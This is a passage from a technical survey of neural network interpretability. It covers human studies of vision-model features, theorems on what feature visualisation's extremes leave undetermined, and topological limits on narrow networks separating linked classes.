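| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

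ViT-B, which is the same size as the four foundation models, does better than all of them on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Networks that did better on practical tasks did not tend to score higher on any of these measures, but six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Participants' confidence only weakly predicted their success. They felt most confident about DINOv2, which came last on clicks and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Colin and colleagues report that confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement, where 1 would be a perfect match. A researcher's sense of having understood a feature is therefore weak evidence that they have understood it, especially since other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a good example of interpretable representation.

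Confidence was a better guide to accuracy in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, where people were more confident and more accurate with photographs. Those participants were told the right answer after every trial, which may have helped them judge their own performance, whereas someone naming a feature in ordinary research gets no such feedback.

The clicking results depend partly on the heatmaps. A heatmap is an estimate of where a feature is active, so a participant who clicks in the right place can lose points if the estimate is wrong. When clicks are scored against HSIC heatmaps, all the scores fall. The broad order stays the same, but ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S drops below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The large gaps between ViT-B and both DINOv2 and SigLIP are more reliable.

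Networks whose features are active in small areas did better. The rank correlation of this concentration was 0.91 with the click score and 0.82 with agreement. A feature confined to a dog's ear gives viewers something more definite to look for than one spread over a whole scene. But participants also saw the heatmaps, and a small bright spot is a clearer hint than a diffuse glow, so the result may reflect the display as well as the features.

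The study also can't show which part of the display helped, because everyone saw the MACO image, the photographs and the heatmaps together. It provides no evidence that the MACO image added anything to the photographs.

The choice of features also limits the comparison. Colin and colleagues selected the features that mattered most for classifying 559 ImageNet photographs, which gave 545 to 1,305 per network, compared with 84 units per network in the 2023 study. This selection concentrates on features that affect decisions, but it leaves out earlier layers and features that are rarely important. It may also favour networks that learned from labelled photographs, because their training resembles the selection task.

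No one has a direct way to check a free description against the network itself. Plausibility scores depend on CLIP, although six other image-text models also rank ViT-B first and SigLIP last among the five networks of equal size. A description can probably also score well by naming something that merely appears alongside the feature in the photographs.

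## What a unit's maximum leaves unknown

Even a perfect picture of the input that a unit responds to most would leave much of the unit's behaviour open. Take two units that each receive two pixels, x and y, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y

g(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y.

Units f and g both output their minimum, 0, when pixels x and y are black, and their maximum, 1, when both pixels are white. Activation maximisation therefore gives the same white image for each unit. But when x is white and y is black, f outputs 0.9 and g outputs 0.1. Someone who knows only a unit's maximum and minimum can't tell whether it is f or g, so they can't predict whether it will respond strongly or weakly to that input.

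Geirhos and colleagues turned this observation into a set of theorems. They also checked whether class pictures from an ordinary network activate its layers the way photographs do.

### Predicting a unit from its extremes

In the theorems, a unit is a function that takes a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and returns an activation in the same range. The viewer learns an input that minimises the function, an input that maximises it, and the activation at each. A decoder is any rule that uses this information to predict the activation for every possible input, whether it is a formula, a program or the judgement of a person with long experience of such pictures. This setting favours feature visualisation because it assumes that the search has found the true maximum and minimum, whereas gradient ascent can stop at a lower local maximum.

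A decoder that always predicts the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum works moderately well for every function. If the activation ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, a constant guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.3, which is half the range. This guess uses only the two activation values and not the images, so an informative image ought to allow a better guess.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, no decoder can guarantee a better prediction. For any unit and any decoder, there is a unit with the same four facts for which the decoder is wrong by at least half the range on some input. The idea of the proof needs only two functions of a single input:

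p(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

q(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x).

The function p stays at 0 until x reaches 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The function q climbs to 1 by the time x reaches 0.5 and then stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.5, p is 0 and q is 1. Whatever the decoder predicts there, its distances from 0 and from 1 add up to at least 1, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 about one of the two functions. (Because of the flat stretches, each function reaches one of its extremes at many inputs. Tilting these stretches very slightly removes the ties and barely changes the values at 0.5.)

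The same pair shows that knowing a unit's maximum and minimum isn't enough even to tell which of the two the activation for a new input will be closer to. At x = 0.5, p is closer to its minimum and q is closer to its maximum. Both functions are simple enough for a network to compute with a single ReLU unit.

### What extra knowledge helps

A viewer may know something about the unit besides its extremes. Geirhos and colleagues worked through ten cases, from no knowledge to knowing that the unit always gives the same output. In the table, "no" means that no decoder can guarantee success, though some predictions may still succeed.

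| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation exactly, or within any chosen error? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| Training minimised the network's average error | No | No |
| Its output changes at most L times as fast as its input | No | Only for small L |
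| It is made of straight pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The functions p and q account for several of these rows. Both are made of straight pieces, like any function a ReLU network computes, and both are monotonic, meaning that the output never falls as the input rises. Knowing that training minimised the average error doesn't help to tell them apart, because p is the best fit to some training data and q is the best fit to other data. A viewer who knew the data exactly could work out the best fit without any picture.

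The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. This rules out q but still allows many functions below the line. The functions x and max(0, 2x − 1) are both convex and have the same extremes, yet at x = 0.5 they give 0.5 and 0. A decoder must therefore be wrong by at least 0.25 about one of them. This is a quarter of the range, the bound that Geirhos and colleagues proved. Steeper functions increase this minimum error. At x = 0.9, max(0, 10x − 9) is 0 while the straight line gives 0.9, so the decoder must be wrong by at least 0.45 about one of them.

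A limit L on how fast the output can change, known as a Lipschitz constant, helps only when it is tight. Suppose the activation rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If L is 2 or more, both p and q are possible, and the halfway guess again gives the best guarantee. If L is 1.2, the activation at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. If L is 1, the activation must rise in a straight line, so it can be predicted exactly.

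This help depends on the input being a single number. Geirhos and colleagues measure a change of input by the largest change in any of its numbers. By that measure, f and g both have L = 1, the smallest value that allows a rise from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1). They still differ by 0.8 when only one pixel is white, so for images even the tightest possible limit may not be enough.

An affine function is a weighted sum plus a constant, like a unit without its nonlinearity. With one input its graph is a straight line, and two points determine a line. With two inputs the extremes may no longer determine the weights, as f and g show. (The paper's proof for two inputs treats a minimum at (0, 0) as enough to recover the function, which f and g contradict. The theorem still holds, because it relies on other pairs, such as x and 1 − y.)

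The search's result depends on how its inputs are limited. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regularised search could reveal an affine unit. If the input's length is fixed at 1, the best input again points in the direction of the weights. It is about (0.99, 0.11) for f and (0.11, 0.99) for g, so the pictures differ. If each pixel's brightness is limited instead, both searches end in the same corner of the allowed range. But deep units are not affine, so a length penalty won't generally recover them.

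The photographs that activate a unit most have the same limitation as computed images. Two functions can have the same five or ten highest peaks and differ elsewhere, even close to those peaks. Telling them apart requires evidence about moderate and low activations.

### How much the worst case matters

The theorems concern the worst input and the worst unit, and a viewer may predict most other responses well. Suppose a viewer expects a strong response when x is above 0.5 and a weak one when it is below. If all values of x are equally likely, this rule is right three quarters of the time for either p or q. The theorems are therefore consistent with experiments in which people predicted units' responses better than chance.

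Geirhos and colleagues argue that a viewer who succeeds with one unit would fail with another that has the same extremes, and cannot know in advance which unit they have. This is true across all possible units, but training may produce one kind far more often than the other. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to learn. This makes such units possible but doesn't establish how often they arise. That question remains open, and they say answering it would require a much better theory of what training produces.

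In at least some real cases, the maximum gives a poor account of ordinary behaviour. The image feature that showed tennis balls at its highest activations, for example, also responded moderately to empty courts. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) reports a related result for a diffusion model. It measured how often each feature was among the most active at each denoising step. For one feature, the strongest computed picture came from a step where this happened less often than at another step. The strength of a feature's best picture therefore does not measure how often the feature is used.

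If simple functions are easier to reconstruct from their extremes, units that behave more linearly should be easier for people to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units with scores from human prediction experiments. They started activation maximisation from each unit's 20 most activating photographs and measured the angle between successive gradients. The angle is zero for a perfectly linear unit because its gradient never changes direction.

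The results only weakly support the prediction. People did better on units whose gradients turned less at the start of the search, with a rank correlation of −0.36, but the relationship was weaker over all 512 steps. The distance of the search path from a straight line had a correlation of only 0.02 with the human scores.

People with access to a network can also deliberately alter it so that its visualisations no longer match its behaviour on ordinary images.

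### Comparing class pictures with photographs

To test ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues asked whether a network processes a class picture the way it processes photographs of that class. Cat photographs share features such as paws and fur, so they should activate some of the same units on the way to the "cat" output. A picture that explains how the network recognises cats should activate those units too.

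They used GoogLeNet, which they call Inception-V1, and pictures made with the 2017 Fourier method. They chose units in the last layer because each of those units is known to stand for one class. For each of ten randomly chosen classes, they computed ten pictures and compared them with correctly classified photographs from the ImageNet validation set. Comparing all the photographs would have taken about 1,800 years at three calculations a second, so they sampled the pairs.

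The comparison in each layer uses Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two images put the layer's activations in the same order from lowest to highest, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The raw figure is hard to interpret alone. Some units respond to nearly every image, for instance, which makes any two images look similar. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measured two baselines in every layer. Let s be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, d the average between photographs of different classes, and v the average between a class's pictures and its photographs. The normalised similarity is

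(v − d)/(s − d).

The value is 1 if the pictures resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 if the pictures resemble those photographs no more than photographs of other classes do. If s is 0.50, d is 0.40 and v is 0.42, the value is 0.2. The formula becomes unstable when s and d are nearly equal, so Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where the two differed by less than 0.01. They also smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers.

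In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the normalised similarity was about 0, meaning that the activations for a computed cat picture differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas did. Similarity rose in the last third. Using cosine similarity or Pearson correlation instead gave the same overall result.

The rise probably comes from the search itself, which raises a class score mainly by activating units in the preceding layer that have large positive weights. Photographs of the class tend to activate those units too. In earlier layers, many different patterns can lead to the same late activations, and the search may find one that no photograph produces.

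Similar late activations don't prove that the network reached them in the same way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) addresses the same problem for heatmaps of the pixels that matter to a decision. It too compares activations layer by layer, but adds an intervention to test whether the output depends on the parts that the heatmap identifies.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether computed pictures fail only because they look unlike the training photographs. They used ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, and NINCO, which contains photographs of things outside those classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class within either collection were still much more alike than computed pictures and ImageNet photographs were. Unfamiliar photographs therefore do not produce the same failure. But NINCO images are still photographs, so the computed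 pictures may fail because they are much stranger than anything in that collection.

The check also compares activations position by position, so each of the largest layer's 802,816 values enters the calculation separately. If a picture repeats an eye across the frame, it may activate the right channels in places where few photographs do, which would lower its score. Photographs of one class also differ in layout, so the baseline allows for part of this effect. Averaging each channel over its positions would show how much of the mismatch remains when layout is ignored.

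The result is strong evidence against treating these class pictures as a guide to the earlier stages of recognition. It is weaker evidence about inner units, which researchers more often want to visualise, because the experiment tested only last-layer units, in one network and with one method.

### Starting from a photograph

Methods that keep computed images natural might do better on a check like this one. VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, matches the activations of real images, which should help. But their accuracy scores, realism metrics and user studies measure other things, so they don't show whether it does.

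*Feature Accentuation* (2024) did run a version of the check. Its method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and looks for the image x that maximises

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.

Here a is the target activation, h is the list of activations in an early layer, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the photograph. At every step, the program applies the same random crops and noise to both images. The resulting image exaggerates whatever in the photograph increases the target activation. In one example, the network had labelled a barber's shop a truck. In the accentuated version, a wrinkled curtain looks more like the side of a truck, which suggests why the network made the mistake.

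The test used 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and measured similarity with Pearson correlation. Conventional visualisations again did poorly, but accentuated images were on average more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to one another. The comparison left out each image's own starting photograph because including it would have inflated the score.

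An image can score above the photographs' own baseline by correlating with them more strongly than they correlate with one another. Suppose each photograph's activations combine a part shared by the whole class with an unrelated individual part of equal variance. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5, while an image containing only the shared part has a correlation of about 0.71 with each photograph. Accentuation may work this way, by strengthening features typical of the class at the expense of individual ones.

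Gradient ascent can produce images that the network processes much as it does photographs. But the method makes this similarity easier to achieve, since it starts from a photograph and penalises departures from it. Without the penalty, the network processed the images more like ordinary visualisations. A strong penalty gave excellent similarity in early layers but worse similarity in later ones, so an intermediate penalty worked best.

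Accentuation is also narrower in scope. It shows what a unit responds to in a particular photograph, and even then it can mislead. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, bus-like details appeared, although "school bus" was among the classes the photograph most inhibited. They therefore recommend adding a mask that shows only the regions where the feature was originally present. In a prediction test, people were right 58 per cent of the time with accentuated images and 56 per cent with photographs.

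### Exploration and confirmation

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient, because it cannot show which of two things that appear together a unit responds to. In their example, a unit responds only to grass, but every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass the check, but a viewer could still wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

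They endorse feature visualisation for exploratory work but advise against relying on it for confirmation. In exploratory work, a picture can give the researcher a hypothesis they might not have thought of, such as that a unit responds to cows. A wrong hypothesis wastes some time, but later tests can expose it. Confirmatory work tests whether the hypothesis is true, and the picture is poor evidence for that because units with very different behaviour can share the same maximum.

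To confirm the hypothesis about cows, a researcher could measure the unit's activation on cows indoors, on empty fields and on other animals standing on grass. If the hypothesis is right, activation should be low on the empty fields and the other animals, but the unit's maximum does not guarantee this. To show that the unit affects the network's decisions, the researcher also has to change the unit and see whether the decisions change, as in the experiment on the golf ball feature.

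Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining computed pictures with real examples and running their check on every new visualisation method. For stronger guarantees, they suggest either moving away from activation maximisation or building networks whose units have a simpler, known structure. With simpler units, a picture of the maximum would reveal more about the rest of the function, but nobody has yet shown that a network built this way can both keep its accuracy and produce reliable pictures.

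## Layers as stretching and folding of space

A picture of one unit reveals little about how a layer separates classes, because separation depends on where the layer puts the whole dataset. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), an essay Chris Olah wrote three years before *Feature Visualization*, examines this separation in networks with so few units per layer that a drawing can show the entire activation space. Olah treated each layer as a deformation of this space. He then used topology, the mathematics of properties that survive stretching and bending, to show that such networks cannot separate the classes in some datasets.

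### A disc inside a ring

A tanh layer with as many outputs as inputs computes tanh(Wx + b), where W is the matrix of weights and b the list of biases. If W is invertible, meaning that another matrix can undo its effect, the layer is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse. It can stretch and squeeze space but can't tear, glue or fold it. The proof takes the layer's three operations in turn:

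1. Multiplying by W is continuous, and so is multiplying by the inverse matrix, which undoes it.
2. Adding b shifts every point by the same amount, and subtracting b shifts it back.
3. The function tanh is continuous and always rising, so it has a continuous inverse on the range from −1 to 1. Applied to each coordinate, it squeezes the whole space into a cube without merging any two points.

A chain of homeomorphisms is another homeomorphism, so adding more layers of this kind changes nothing.

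Let class A be the disc of points less than 1/3 from the origin of the plane, and class B the ring of points between 2/3 and 1 from it. Olah claims that no network of any depth can separate them perfectly unless one of its layers has at least three units.

Suppose every layer has two units and an invertible matrix. The network turns a circle drawn within the ring into a closed loop. The centre of the disc ends up at a point p inside that loop, because a homeomorphism can't move a point from the inside to the outside. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) explain in *Augmented Neural ODEs* why no flat boundary can then separate p from the loop. Any straight line through p meets the loop on both sides of p. The classifier's score is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its value at p lies between its values at those two points. If the score is positive all round the loop, it is also positive at p.

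If a layer's matrix isn't invertible, the layer flattens the plane onto a line or a single point. Every line in some direction collapses to a single point. The line through p in that direction meets the loop, so a point of the disc and a point of the ring land on the same spot, and no later layer can separate them.

Olah trained a network with one hidden layer of two units on this problem, and it reached 80 per cent accuracy. The proof covers tanh and similar smooth functions but not ReLU, which isn't a homeomorphism because it sends all negative numbers to zero.

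### Bending into a spare dimension

One more unit per layer removes the difficulty, as a one-dimensional version shows. Class A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B consists of two outer intervals, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. With one tanh or ReLU unit per layer, the network's output can only keep rising or keep falling along the line, apart from flat stretches. A therefore stays between the two halves of B or merges with one of them, and no threshold separates the classes. Two ReLU units in one layer are enough:

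h₁ = max(0, x − ½)

h₂ = max(0, −x − ½).

Every point of A goes to (0, 0). The right half of B lands on the first axis, between (1/6, 0) and (1/2, 0), and the left half lands on the second axis, between (0, 1/6) and (0, 1/2). The line h₁ + h₂ = 1/12 separates the classes. The layer has bent the number line into a right angle, with A at the corner and B along the two arms.

The disc and the ring need three ReLU units. Each unit measures how far a point lies in one of three directions in the plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. At a distance r from the centre, the three activations add up to between 0.87r and r. The total is at most 0.33 on the disc and at least 0.57 on the ring, so the plane h₁ + h₂ + h₃ = 0.45 separates them.

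Keup and Helias (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, argue that ordinary networks make classes separable mainly in this way. When a layer has more units than the data have dimensions, a ReLU unit can bend the data into an unused direction and expose a region that used to lie inside. (They call this folding, but the bend can keep all the points apart. Folding in the sense used here lays one part of space over another.)

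One test of this folding used networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to classify poker hands described by ten numbers. If a unit bends the data usefully, some classes should fall on both sides of its threshold, with a gap in between. Training produced such units, and silencing ten of them reduced accuracy far more than silencing ten other units. But this is a single small task, and its whole-number inputs produce gaps of their own.

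### Layers as continuous motion

Olah also proved that a layer of the first kind, with an invertible matrix and tanh, amounts to an ambient isotopy, a gradual movement of the whole space that is a homeomorphism at every moment. For a layer with at least two units, this movement can be built in three stages, with t running from 0 to 1 in each. First, the matrix changes gradually from the identity, which leaves every point in place, to W. This requires W to have a positive determinant; if it is negative, swapping two units makes it positive. Next, the shift grows as tb. Finally, each coordinate x moves along (1 − t)x + t tanh(x), which preserves the order of points throughout.

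So animations that show a layer smoothly deforming its data are mathematically legitimate. It also follows that if a network of such layers, each three units wide, separates two closed loops in space, its layers give a way to pull the loops apart. Linked rings cannot be pulled apart in three dimensions, so the network needs a fourth dimension to separate them.

Some networks are continuous motions by design. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input, so h becomes h + f(h). If we make the corrections ever smaller and more numerous, the data follow a differential equation,

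dh/dt = f(h, t),

and the model is called a neural ODE, for ordinary differential equation. Dupont and colleagues prove that the resulting flow is a homeomorphism, provided that f doesn't change too abruptly. Two points can never meet, because running the equation backwards from the meeting point would give only one past. Nearby points also stay nearby, since their distance grows by a factor of at most e^(Ct) for some constant C. The same holds in reverse, so the inverse is continuous too.

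Such a flow can't even swap the numbers −1 and 1, because the difference between them would have to go from 2 to −2, passing through zero. A residual block can swap them in one jump with f(h) = −2h, since h − 2h = −h. The corresponding flow, run for one unit of time, only multiplies every number by about 0.14.

When Dupont and colleagues trained a neural ODE on a disc and a ring, it eventually fit the training data, because the data were separate points and the flow could push the disc out through the gaps between the ring's points. This flow was complicated and needed many more calculation steps, and the model did badly on new points from regions missing from the training set. Adding a coordinate that starts at zero solved the problem, because the flow could then lift the disc out of the plane. *On Second Order Behaviour in Augmented Neural ODEs* (2020) describes another solution, in which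 each point has a velocity as well as a position. Points can then pass through each other in space if their velocities differ, so the velocities serve as extra coordinates.

Adding channels of zeros also raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, from 53.7 to 60.6 per cent with the same number of weights. Extra channels could make a flow easier to learn for many reasons, so this doesn't show that any class of photographs surrounds another.

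### Two linked rings

Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, proved a more general impossibility theorem that includes ReLU. Their main example is the Hopf link, two circles of radius 1 joined like links of a chain, with one circle per class. Circle X is centred at the origin and lies in the plane where the third coordinate is zero. Circle Y is centred at (1, 0, 0) and lies in the plane where the second coordinate is zero.

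The linking number counts how many times one closed curve winds through another, with passages in opposite directions cancelling out. We can find it here by filling X with a flat disc and checking where Y passes through the disc. Y crosses the plane of X at (2, 0, 0), outside the disc, and at (0, 0, 0), inside it. Y therefore passes through the disc once, so the linking number is 1 or −1, depending on the directions in which we trace the circles.

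Gauss's formula gives the number for any two curves that don't touch:

link(X, Y) = (1/4π) ∮∮ (x − y) · (dx × dy) / |x − y|³.

We can draw an arrow from every point y of one curve to every point x of the other. The integral measures how many times the directions of these arrows cover the sphere of all possible directions, and it is always a whole number. Moving the curves slightly can change the integral only slightly, but a whole number can't change by less than one, so the integral stays the same until the curves touch.

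The linking number describes how two shapes are arranged in space relative to each other, while Betti numbers count each shape's own pieces and holes. A narrow ReLU layer can change the Betti numbers by filling a hole or merging two pieces, but it can't unlink two rings.

If a plane separates two curves, we can shrink each curve to a point on its own side. The curves never touch as they shrink, so their linking number doesn't change. Once they are points, all the arrows from one to the other point the same way and cover no area on the sphere, so the linking number must have been zero from the start. A classifier that ends in a flat boundary therefore has to bring the linking number of the Hopf link to zero before its last layer.

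Ren and Lim show that a network three units wide can't unlink two linked classes if its activation function is monotonic, as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all are. The two classes must stay apart in every layer, because once two points have merged, no later layer can separate them. While the classes stay apart, neither the matrices nor the activations can bring the linking number to zero.

An invertible matrix followed by a shift is a homeomorphism of the whole space, so linked curves stay linked. The map can change only the sign of their linking number, by mirroring them.

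For a rising activation σ, move every point x gradually to σ(x) along the straight path (1 − t)x + tσ(x). A point of one ring and a point of the other differ in at least one coordinate. The activation can't reverse their order in that coordinate, so they stay apart there for as long as t is below 1. They could meet only at the very end, and that would mean the layer had merged the classes. The rings therefore never touch and the linking number stays the same. (A falling activation is a rising one followed by a reflection, so again only the sign can change.)

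A matrix that isn't invertible flattens space along some direction, as a shadow does. If the shadows of the two rings didn't touch, we could slide one ring along that direction without hitting the other, because its shadow would stay where it was. Eventually a plane would separate the rings, so their linking number would be zero. Their linking number isn't zero, so the shadows must touch, and the layer merges points from different classes.

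The same proof works in d dimensions for closed shapes of dimensions m and n when m + n + 1 = d. A point and a circle in the plane meet this condition, and their linking number is the number of times the circle goes round the point. The theorem therefore extends Olah's claim about the disc and the ring to ReLU networks two units wide.

### Escaping by folding

The proof fails for an activation that decreases in one place and increases in another. For example, the absolute value moves −3 to 3 and leaves 1 in place, so the point that starts at −3 passes 1 on the way. Two curves can therefore pass through each other during the move, even if they are apart at the beginning and the end. Ren and Lim say in their conference slides that ReLU only bends space, while the absolute value folds it.

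Their construction starts from the Hopf link turned by 90 degrees, with X(t) = (cos t, sin t, 0) and Y(s) = (0, 1 + cos s, sin s) in coordinates (a, b, c).

1. Replace b by its absolute value. Y doesn't change, because its b is never negative. X becomes a half-circle traced there and back, so the linking number is already zero.
2. Replace b by 1 − b.
3. Replace all three coordinates by their absolute values.

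X now consists of the points (|cos t|, 1 − |sin t|, 0), and Y of the points (0, |cos s|, |sin s|). The absolute values of an angle's sine and cosine add up to at least 1. The score b + c − a is therefore at most 0 on X and at least 1 on Y, so the plane b + c − a = ½ separates the rings.

A residual block can compute this fold with ReLU alone, because

|x| = x + 2 max(0, −x).

For x = −3 this gives −3 + 6 = 3, and for x = 3 it gives 3 + 0 = 3. The block's skip connection supplies the first term and its ReLU branch supplies the second. A plain network could produce the same fold with two ReLU units per coordinate, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The skip connection therefore acts partly as extra hidden width, because it carries x forward while the branch computes the other term.

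GELU, the standard activation in transformers, can fold space on its own. It multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. As x increases, the output falls to a minimum of −0.17 near x = −0.75 and then rises, so inputs of −2 and −0.1 both give about −0.05. The network can shift and scale the data so that the part to be folded lies across this dip.

Attention can fold as well. An attention layer replaces each position in a sequence by a weighted average over positions, with weights that depend on the input. Ren and Lim enter each coordinate twice, as two positions with different position codes. With the weights they give as an example, the output at the second position is

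x + 1/(1 + e^(25x + 3.5)).

This falls from 0.62 at x = −0.2 to 0.03 near zero, then rises to 0.20 at x = 0.2. This lopsided V is enough for a fold once the data have been scaled to fit. But two copies of each coordinate take up twice as many dimensions, so the comparison with a plain network three units wide isn't quite fair.

### What trained networks do with the rings

Ren and Lim thickened the two rings and sampled 3,000 points from each. They trained networks three units wide on 80 per cent of the points and tested them on the rest, with 30 random starts for every setting. The table gives the average test accuracy in per cent, with the best run in brackets.

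| Depth | Plain ReLU | GELU | ReLU with skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.3 (92.8) | 89.3 (92.9) | 97.5 (100) |
| 5 | 77.1 (92.5) | 90.0 (100) | 98.5 (100) |
| 8 | 63.1 (92.6) | 91.1 (100) | 97.5 (100) |
| 12 | 57.7 (91.6) | 91.2 (100) | – |
| 16 | 53.5 (91.4) | 72.8 (92.6) | – |
| 20 | 50.3 (54.4) | 52.8 (90.1) | – |

No plain ReLU network scored above 92.8 per cent at any depth, while the best GELU runs reached 100 per cent at depths 5 to 12. The residual networks, which Ren and Lim trained at depths 3 to 8, averaged between 96.6 and 98.5 per cent. (Each residual block contains two layers, so equal depth doesn't mean equal computation.)

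The theorem implies that plain ReLU networks will fall short of 100 per cent, but it doesn't imply a limit near 93. Cutting a tiny gap in one ring would unlink the pair, so the theorem allows a network to classify every point outside that gap correctly. Ren and Lim therefore describe the limit as one that holds under their training procedure. The fall in accuracy with depth is a failure of training rather than a result of topology, since a deeper ReLU network could pass the data through its extra layers unchanged. GELU's averages of about 90 per cent suggest that training also failed to find the available fold in most runs.

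Ren and Lim found better evidence for the mechanism by following the rings through the layers in the best run of each type at depth 5. The rings started 0.83 apart. In the plain ReLU network, the gap shrank to 0.06 after the first layer and to zero after the second, so the network had pushed the rings into each other. In the GELU network, the linking number was zero after the first layer, and later layers widened the gap from 0.11 to 1.41. The network with skip connections also unlinked the rings in its first layer and finished with a gap of 3.73. In a separate experiment on a disc and a ring, a residual network two units wide learned a first block close to the formula for |x|.

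The results are less clear-cut in five dimensions, where the team linked pairs of ordinary spherical surfaces and trained networks five units wide. With one linked pair, the best of 100 plain ReLU runs scored 98.6 per cent and the best with skip connections scored 100 per cent. With ten pairs, plain ReLU reached 87.9 per cent, skip connections 85.4 and GELU 91.1. Skip connections make folding possible, but they gave no advantage over plain ReLU with ten pairs.

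### Looking for links in photographs

Each CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Ren and Lim reduced these to three with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They joined neighbouring points of the same class into loops and computed the linking numbers between loops of different classes. They repeated this 11 times for all 45 pairs of classes, using freshly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the photographs. For 27 pairs they found links in at least 70 per cent of the runs. Deer and dogs were linked in 91 per cent of the runs, while frogs and ships were linked in 18 per cent.

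They then trained classifiers on these two pairs, with no layer wider than the input. Without skip connections, the best non-monotonic activation scored 90.8 per cent on deer and dogs, against 89.6 for the best monotonic one. On frogs and ships the scores were 97.9 and 97.8. Skip connections removed the difference, as the theory predicts. Across all the pairs, classes with more consistent links were confused more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.48. The average distance between the classes' pixels was a slightly weaker predictor, at 0.41.

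Ren and Lim call this evidence suggestive and stress that it is only a correlation. Visual similarity could account for both the links and the mistakes, since deer look more like dogs than frogs look like ships. They also warn that the links exist in a three-dimensional projection and may not exist in the full pixel space. Using random projections instead of PCA, they found links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, compared with 21 for PCA in the same test, so projecting to three dimensions seems to produce links very easily.

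These loops can't be linked in pixel space, because two loops can be linked only in three dimensions. The arrows from points on a shape of dimension m to points on a shape of dimension n point in a set of directions with at most m + n dimensions, while the sphere of all directions in d-dimensional space has d − 1. If m + n is smaller than d − 1, the arrows miss some direction, and we can slide one shape away along it without touching the other. For two classes of photographs to be linked in 3,072 dimensions, their manifolds' dimensions would have to total at least 3,071. The manifold hypothesis, which motivates this approach, is that the manifolds have far fewer dimensions. In their lay summary of *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim write that they found such tangles in real photographs, but their evidence doesn't establish this.

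### How much width is enough

In d dimensions, d + 1 units per layer are enough to remove the obstruction. Hanin and Sellke proved in 2017 that ReLU networks of this width can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, given enough depth. Ren and Lim apply this to a function that equals 1 on the first class and 2 on the second. An approximation whose error is always below ½ separates the classes, however tangled they are. The network only has to compute the right label, so it doesn't need to unlink the classes in the original space. A network with d units per layer and a monotonic activation cannot separate linked classes, so d + 1 is the minimum width.

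In practice, accuracy doesn't rise sharply at this threshold. Ren and Lim placed ten linked pairs of three-dimensional spheres in seven dimensions and trained plain ReLU networks of depth 5. Average accuracy was 87.9 per cent with seven units per layer and 86.7 with eight, the width at which the obstruction disappears. It rose to 95.4 per cent with 14 units and 98.8 with 21. A network that is wide enough in principle may still need far more depth, or better training, than these had.

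Most image networks expand the data into more dimensions early on. For example, a first layer that turns a 32 by 32 colour image into six channels of 28 by 28 takes in 3,072 numbers and outputs 4,704. The theorems apply to narrower parts of a network, such as the small projections inside an attention head or the bottleneck of an autoencoder, where a few units have to carry all the information. Ren and Lim prove that if two linked shapes lie in a flat d-dimensional region, no autoencoder with a bottleneck of d units and monotonic activations can make them separable. This restricted scope fits Olah's later experience, reported in a 2025 discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*, that topology helped little with real networks.

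Even at a bottleneck, the theorems exclude only perfect results. A network can't compress a circle to a single number and reconstruct it exactly, because no part of a line has the shape of a circle. But it can cut the circle at one point, lay it out along the line and rejoin it with errors only near the cut. *Why should autoencoders work* proves in general that such compression can succeed up to small errors. Keup and Helias give a similar example for the disc and the ring, in which a seven-layer ReLU network with two units per layer very nearly separates the classes by shaving the ring away piece by piece.

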